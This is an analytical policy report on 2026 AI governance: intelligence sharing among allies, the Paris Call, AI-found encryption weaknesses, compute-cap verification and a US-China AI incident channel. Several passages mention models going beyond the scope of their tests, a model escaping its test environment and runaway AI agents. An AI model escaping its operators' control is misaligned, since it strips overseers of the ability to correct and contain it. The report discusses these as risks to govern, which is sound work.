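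The ministers only "discussed" the characteristics of a model that might call for more government attention. They did not agree on a list of characteristics, a threshold, or a procedure for telling each other when a model crosses one. They also shared lessons from national exercises in which officials had rehearsed an AI crisis.

The commitment on access soon looked weak. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, six days after the meeting, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Similar American organisations did test it, according to a Financial Times story summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. The company's reasons are unconfirmed, so this may have been a business decision made without any government's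 involvement. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Even so, Britain's early access evidently depends on whether each developer chooses to grant it for each model.

### Incident alerts in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France gathered a broader group, including companies as well as states, to sign the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies and was still open. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.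 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the US government did not, nor did Australia, New Zealand or China.

The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts essential. However, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and early signs of serious harm. They see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no threshold for what counts as serious, and it names no office to receive the report.

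*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. That is fair, but the declaration usefully covers early signs of harm, since a company that waits until damage is certain gives other governments no time to prepare. It also helps that the declaration includes developers, who usually know about an incident before any government does. The US government has promised nothing under the Paris Call, so if a model escaped its test environment in California, a warning to Britain could still depend on whether Anthropic or OpenAI chose to contact the British government. Warnings between the US and Chinese governments would need a separate channel.

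### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Encryption provides the clearest recent test of how governments share an AI-related finding. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and in 2026 each discovered weaknesses in encryption methods that the internet relies on. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

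On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office first told the public that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, on the same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and an operator may need to start well before an attack is possible. Many readers nevertheless took the second message as a sign that the first was too calm.

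The timing made things worse, because Anthropic had published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the new standards two days earlier, and the American agencies did not make clear whether their warning concerned that research. On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to identify the affected methods and said that questions about who had found the weakness, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". This is how the third party rule is supposed to work, with Britain able to confirm that the finding existed while the Americans controlled the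 details.

| Who | How they learned of the finding | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Anthropic and OpenAI reported it | Warned the public and promised earlier deadlines |
| Britain's NCSC | Classified channel from its US partner | Confirmed the finding and kept its deadlines |
| Cloudflare, an American internet company | A briefing, according to its chief executive | Backed the US advice |
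| European Commission | No known private briefing | Said it shared American concerns |
| German cyber authorities | No known private briefing | Did not rule out shorter deadlines |

*Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026), published two days after the US warning, is the source for the European reactions. European governments may have learned more in private, and so may Australia, Canada and New Zealand, whose roles are not public. But if the table is complete, an American company learned more than the European Commission, which has to help set the pace for 27 countries.

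The lack of detail caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts piecing together clues from official advice, while the people who knew the facts were, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. One expert drew conclusions from which methods the NSA had told operators to remove, so even a vague warning can reveal information. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that others feared banks would be exposed within days or weeks. Conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets, and on 5 December the government and the companies coordinated statements to calm them (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too hastily and cause outages.

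Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, but he argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw favours secrecy and probably does not cover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. A foreign government that gets such a warning from the NSA has reason to ask the same question, since the agency both protects networks and breaks into them.

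Before publishing its unrelated research, Anthropic showed it to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who published their own assessment that the research did not threaten cryptography in use. A similar panel, with members from several countries, could have examined the secret finding and told the public how serious it was without describing it. That would be a small version of Carnegie and Carson's remedy. It would work only if the panel could also say which kinds of organisation needed to act first.

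### How early to tell partners

One reason not to warn partners is that the warning could leak, since every additional recipient is another person who might talk or another network that a spy might break into. A description of a flaw can also help someone exploit it, and an allied intelligence service might want to use the flaw rather than fix it. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, and they might test or report less if competitors or customers soon heard about weaknesses they had disclosed to a government. The same concerns apply to giving partners a model that can find flaws, because a stolen or misused account could help attackers.

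The case for sharing early is that partners need time to prepare and secrecy may achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, and their joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research. If others can make the same discovery, secrecy mainly delays the defenders. Chatham House adds that excluding allied AI institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

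Suppose a flaw will take six months to repair, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding it on their own. The chance that they find it before the repair is ready is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Suppose also that each government told about the flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it during those six months. Telling four partners then creates about an 8% risk of a leak, while telling thirty raises it to about 45%. On these invented numbers, it makes sense to tell a few close partners immediately and the rest when the repair is nearly ready.

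Real services can only guess at such figures, and a leak matters less if it reveals too little for an attack. Still, better AI models probably raise attackers' chance of finding a flaw without changing how often governments leak, which strengthens the case for telling partners sooner. The example also assumes that the partners can act on the information. A government that can neither repair the software nor protect its users gains little from knowing early and adds to the risk of a leak.

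### How to tell whether a warning worked

It is hard to tell whether a warning has succeeded, because an absence of attacks could mean either that the warning prevented them or that the threat was exaggerated. Other signs of success are easier to check, and the cases from 2026 show mixed results on them.

| Sign that a warning worked | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Partners heard before the public did | Britain had a classified channel for the cryptography finding; no known notice before the June export controls |
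| Recipients knew what the warning concerned | The June statement named no product or model; the cryptography warning needed a British clarification |
| Someone other than the sender confirmed it | The NCSC called the cryptography finding valid |
| Recipients changed their plans | Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines to the first half of 2027; Britain kept 2030 for its highest-priority systems |
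| Warned organisations suffered less harm than others | No published comparison |
| The source survived | Only the services know |

An unchanged deadline is not necessarily a failure. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and he used the warning to insist that the existing deadlines were not optional. A better measure would be whether the remaining systems are being upgraded faster than before December, particularly those in hospitals, power companies and government, which the traffic figure may not reflect.

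Governments can test how well they pass on warnings before a real emergency. The five countries have each rehearsed an AI crisis at home and could run the next exercise together. One service would notify its partners of a harmless flaw placed in test software, and officials would record when each government received the notice, when a plant operator heard about it and when the operator installed the repair. If the notice reached a partner government in an hour but then sat in a national agency for three weeks, faster intelligence sharing would not fix the delay.

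## Agreeing on AI limits with a rival and checking compliance

A limit on AI requires more trust than a warning, which a state can check or ignore. A state will keep to the limit only while it believes its rival is doing the same. Checking may require inspecting the rival's data centres, which even an honest rival has reasons to refuse.

### Enough access, but not too much

Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this problem with a mathematical model. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. The second state can rely on its own intelligence, or the first can let in inspectors, allow overflights or hand over records. More access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also shows the monitoring state where its rival is weak. A deal is therefore possible only if:

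least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe for the inspected state

Access is "safe" as long as the monitoring state gains more from keeping the deal than from using what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. If its own intelligence is good enough, it needs no access to check compliance, and the problem disappears. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add more inspections.

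In a hypothetical case, state R promises state M not to train any AI model above an agreed size. R would gain 30 points from a secret training run if M missed it and lose 70 if M found it. R no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 30%, because 0.3 × 70 = 0.7 × 30. If each visit to R's data centres has a 10% chance of exposing the run, the chance that n visits expose it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 27% for three visits and 34% for four, so M needs at least four.

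Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 points more to M than a confrontation with R. Each visit adds 3 points to the value of a confrontation to M, for instance by showing which power lines the data centres depend on. M still prefers the deal after six visits, which add 18 points, but would do better to break it after a seventh, which brings the total to 21. Any number of visits from four to six would work.

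| Case | Fewest visits that deter cheating | Most visits that are safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Each visit reveals twice as much | 4 | 3 | No |
| Each visit reveals twice as much, but M's satellites alone have a 20% chance of exposing the run | 2 | 3 | Yes |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states know all these values, and M is unsure only whether R is cheating. Real governments have to guess at them, and can badly misjudge how dangerous an inspection looks to the other side.

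### Evidence from past arms control

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq obstructed them mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him at the time. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials mistook the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

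A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove in their article's appendix that, without a deal, a state in their model would stay closed even if everyone knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. Limits on air forces would have needed inspections, since a factory for civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, and the great powers did not agree on any limits on air forces.

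Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles moved on launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar device, which used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They point out that nobody has a comparable physical measurement for AI.

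These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of it the trade-off caused. A stated fear of spying can also hide other motives. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own military opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

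### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Their first variable is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses look alike, a monitor needs more access. Their second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more each visit reveals about things the deal doesn't cover.

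Nuclear technology shows why the difficulty of telling civilian from military use should be considered separately from how much an inspection would reveal about a state's other activities. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial work, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Many states have accepted such visits.

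Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some of these technologies changed over time, the analysis covers 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970; agreements met few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and artillery; many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
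| **Uses hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology; some agreements, often narrow in scope or closely inspected | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones; only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They also place cyber weapons there, which gives some support to Deeks's comparison between the two. But the group has only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe sorted the technologies themselves. They also left out technologies that only help other weapons work, because states had little reason to limit those. Much military AI is of this kind, so their forecast for AI goes beyond what they tested.

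The forecast also treats AI as one thing, although its parts differ a good deal.

| | Can outsiders tell permitted from forbidden use? | How widely used? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups of AI chips | They can see the building but not what it is computing | Very widely, including for intelligence work | States could check size and location, but need access to check use |
| Trained models | Hardly; one model can summarise novels or intercepts | Very widely | Limits on possession are close to uncheckable |
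| Intelligence software | No | More narrowly, but alongside a service's secrets | One inspection may already reveal too much |

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, similarly places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The choice of rule matters as much as the technology. A limit on the size of training runs requires a monitor to tell large runs from small ones, but not to tell military runs from civilian ones. A ban on using models to pick targets would require the monitor to inspect the targeting software.

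For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour rather than possession. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such an understanding in November and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Such rules need no inspectors, but a rival may discover a breach only after the damage is done.

### Agreements without checks

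States often sign arms-control agreements that contain no means of checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, an Uppsala University blog post by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body has a right of access and can confirm what states report. Others rely on states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

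New agreements with independent verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s. There were none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Wan and colleagues produced these figures at a two-day research workshop, so they are preliminary. One heading describes the 40% as a share of regulated weapons, but in the text it is a share of agreements. A count also gives a minor pact the same weight as a major nuclear treaty. More importantly, an agreement without an oversight clause may still be easy to check. The interwar naval treaties would presumably count as having no oversight, but naval attachés and spies could watch the shipyards.

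Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires rivals to trust each other at a time when both are highly vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, as long as the access it requires doesn't endanger the state being monitored. If Wan and colleagues are right, the United States and China have little chance at present of a deal that relies on inspections, but they could still make one that their intelligence services can check from outside.

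### Intelligence services as monitors and suspects

States can use satellites, intercepts and informants to monitor a rival without its permission, and what they learn can help inspectors decide where to look. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, relies heavily on these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate the world's existing AI chips by combining sales records, power consumption data, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections.

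The same services stand to gain most from whatever else an inspection reveals. An inspector counting chips at a data centre might also learn how often it breaks down, how fast the country could expand its computing power and which buildings are used for secret work. A 1951 CIA report found that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It recommended restricting inspections, even though nothing else could confirm Soviet compliance.

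Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA infiltrated them. Such a body may also miss a hidden site without tips from intelligence services, yet the more it relies on those tips, the more it looks like an extension of the services.

The intelligence services' own computers are a harder problem. If a limit on AI training covers them, inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in each country. But if the agreement exempts national-security sites, either side could move a forbidden training run into one. One compromise would let inspectors count the chips that enter and leave these sites without seeing what they compute. Each side would have to keep the number of chips at these sites too low to finish a forbidden run in a useful time.

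### Monitoring large training runs

Most proposals would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

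*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. Four would cap the number of operations used in training, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. To enforce any of these caps, states would have to track new chips, find existing ones and check what the monitored chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

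Hidden chips are the weak point in checking compliance. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

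The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence services can probably do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on the ceiling. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, a forbidden run would take roughly this long:

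| Hidden chips | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is therefore almost impossible to enforce against a determined state, while enforcing one of 10²⁷ looks feasible. But the higher ceiling permits far more capable models, and becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve what had previously taken nine times as many. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make hidden sites more useful to a state that cheats.

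### Proving what a chip has done

A monitor that knows where chips are must still find out what they are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but inspections require many staff and cannot be continuous. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that developers' own reports don't replace outside checks.

Attestation could reduce the need for visits. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would keep a tally and sign statements with a secret key. The processors in a data centre could combine their tallies into one statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number or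 anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its key and could no longer sign statements.

The device would serve as the neutral inspector that states have struggled to find. But both sides would have to trust its design and the factory that made it, and it would have to resist tampering by a state that holds the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may be less secure.

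*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that avoids part of this problem by recording the traffic into and out of a computing cluster, so the two sides need not agree on a trusted processor. Like attestation, the method does not cover undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues add that owners of chips in unknown locations could decline to install the software attestation requires, and therefore propose beginning with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

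### Three inspections or seven

Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors to check.

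Opponents of a deal can also exploit real technical doubts. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Critics of a complete test ban assumed favourable conditions for this method, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, such as whether a state could split one forbidden run across several companies.

Daley examines a more modest deal than a ceiling, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat check the records. He warns that better monitoring could make even this deal harder to reach, because AI that finds a secret run in chip records can also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A state also has to consider what a rival's future AI might extract from records handed over today.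 If the state restricts access in response, doubts about its compliance grow, hawks in the rival state demand more inspections, and the fear of spying increases again.

The earlier hypothetical shows when this would happen. Suppose AI tools raise each visit's chance of exposing a secret run from 10% to 15%, so that M needs three visits instead of four. If the same tools raise M's advantage from each visit from 3 points to 8, R can safely allow only two, and the deal fails. If the advantage rises only to 6, three visits still work. Better tools therefore help if they improve detection faster than they increase leakage. Daley measures neither, so his argument shows that better tools could make a deal fail, but not that this is becoming more likely.

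### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that engineers can design monitoring to reveal less. The neutron detector did this for missiles, and cryptography might do it for AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a particular record reveals, but he doubts whether a whole monitoring system can limit what a state learns by combining those records with satellite images, job advertisements and intercepts.

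*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes the most optimistic technical case for verification. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. It estimates that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. These findings concern what states could build, so they don't settle whether Washington or Beijing would let the other install verification systems.

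Coe and Vaynman's theory also supports some optimism, because detection never has to be perfect. The 1987 missile treaty succeeded although both sides understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. In the hypothetical case, a 30% chance of detection was enough. The chance would have to be much higher if one secret run could give a state a lasting lead, since the state would gain more by cheating and the punishment might come too late. Daley similarly notes that a state expecting such a lead would have no reason to join even a warning agreement.

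Governments could test verification methods before negotiating a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with American export controls, which already require officials to find out where chips have gone. For example, the time a chip takes to reply to servers in known places can show roughly where it is without a visit, though the method is new. China might well see a system built to enforce American controls as hostile, so a treaty could use the experience gained more easily than the equipment.

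Joint research might be more acceptable to both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing to find out what monitoring systems can detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. These could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Later, American and Chinese teams could run them together on a rented cluster with no secrets on it, and publish the detection rate and how much information leaked.

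## Setting up an AI incident channel between rivals

An AI incident channel is a standing line between two governments for reporting that an AI system has malfunctioned, escaped its operators' control or fallen into the wrong hands. Rivals can agree to set one up even when they cannot agree on limits or inspections. The United States and China agreed to do so in September 2026. A channel can help even if neither side trusts the other's promises, but each has to believe that the messages it receives are genuine and that the other side will read the ones it sends.

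### What the two sides have to settle

The two governments need a common definition of an incident. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes including misuse by criminals or terrorists, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders, while handling clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. But nobody may know in the first hours whether a state is responsible. A workable definition would therefore depend only on what officials can see at the time, such as an AI agent that no known operator controls and that could soon reach critical systems in the other country.

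Such cases are now plausible. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that went beyond the intended scope of their tests that summer. Officials might stop reading alerts closely if every such episode triggered one, but an alert sent only after proven damage would come too late.

The people who answer the line must be on duty day and night, understand the technical details and be able to reach their leaders quickly. Intelligence services already have staff on duty at all hours, and rival services sometimes talk in secret, but if they ran the line, every question would look like an attempt to collect information. A civilian cyber agency would be a better choice, with the intelligence services passing it what they know.

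Acknowledging a message quickly matters more than answering it quickly. A duty officer can confirm receipt within minutes if the rules don't require a minister's approval, while a useful answer may take a day. Both sides also need proof that a message is genuine, and a familiar voice is no longer enough because AI can imitate it. They could use written messages protected by secret keys exchanged in advance, and confirm urgent ones by a second route, such as an embassy.

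Finally, they need a standard form for reporting effects rather than sources, and a rule for how to interpret an unanswered message. Without that rule, silence could look like an admission of guilt.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting grew out of an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November, according to SecurityWeek. American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. China's State Council reported that the Chinese side also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

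The US National Security Council and State Department jointly led the American delegation to the Geneva meeting. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, inferred that Washington wanted an expert discussion of AI risks, while Beijing treated the meeting more as part of the wider US-China relationship. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to the newsletter's *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both delegations pair senior officials with technical experts so that new talks don't stall as the Geneva meeting did.

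In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement created no office or procedure. Brookings (2025) discussed the origins of this principle at a public event two months later. On 19 May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would resume government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

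The first of these talks took place in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

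On 24 September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether it had agreed to an emergency hotline. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied this and suggested asking the department in charge. By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington two days later, both governments had announced an agreement.

### Two versions of one agreement

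The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of results as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments.

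| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
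| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who answers, and how fast | Not stated | Not stated |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text says "AI". Duty officers reading alerts need a single definition, even if diplomats can tolerate the difference.

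The channel's scope is a more serious problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described a way for each government to warn the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. Read literally, this would exclude incidents involving an agent whose origin neither government knows, where a misunderstanding is most likely.

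The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a military AI system malfunctions, they will have to choose between the two channels or send the same message on both.

China had preferred broader, multilateral arrangements. On 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new mechanism looked closer to the American approach. China's foreign ministry stressed the UN's central role in response but said it was willing to keep talking to the United States, as the Russian news agency Sputnik reported in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

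### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what they should report or what should happen after an alert.

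The leaders met on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor a round of the dialogue.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The pledge covers much more than the nuclear decisions addressed in Lima, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not include it.

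By early December, there was no known public report of a separate November round or a working channel. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What older channels suggest

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text rather than speech, so each side could write in its own language and translate the replies carefully. Operators sent test messages around the clock. Each country supplied the secret keys for the messages it sent, and used each key only once. This method doesn't depend on mathematical problems that a computer might one day solve. That would be an advantage for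 an AI incident channel, now that AI has found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. An AI channel could serve the same purpose if, for example, an American agency had to disable a runaway AI agent on servers abroad and China might mistake this for an attack.

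The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes causing collisions. The agreement banned mock attacks and set signals for ships to use, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations in the early 1970s probably helped. The agreement did not limit either fleet or require inspections.

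AI officials could copy the annual review more easily than the signals. A captain can usually see which country a warship belongs to, but an AI agent is harder to tie to one country because it may use a Chinese model, run on an American server and work for a criminal in a third country.

The military lines between the United States and China have a poorer record. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The problem in 2023 was political, so better equipment would not have solved it.

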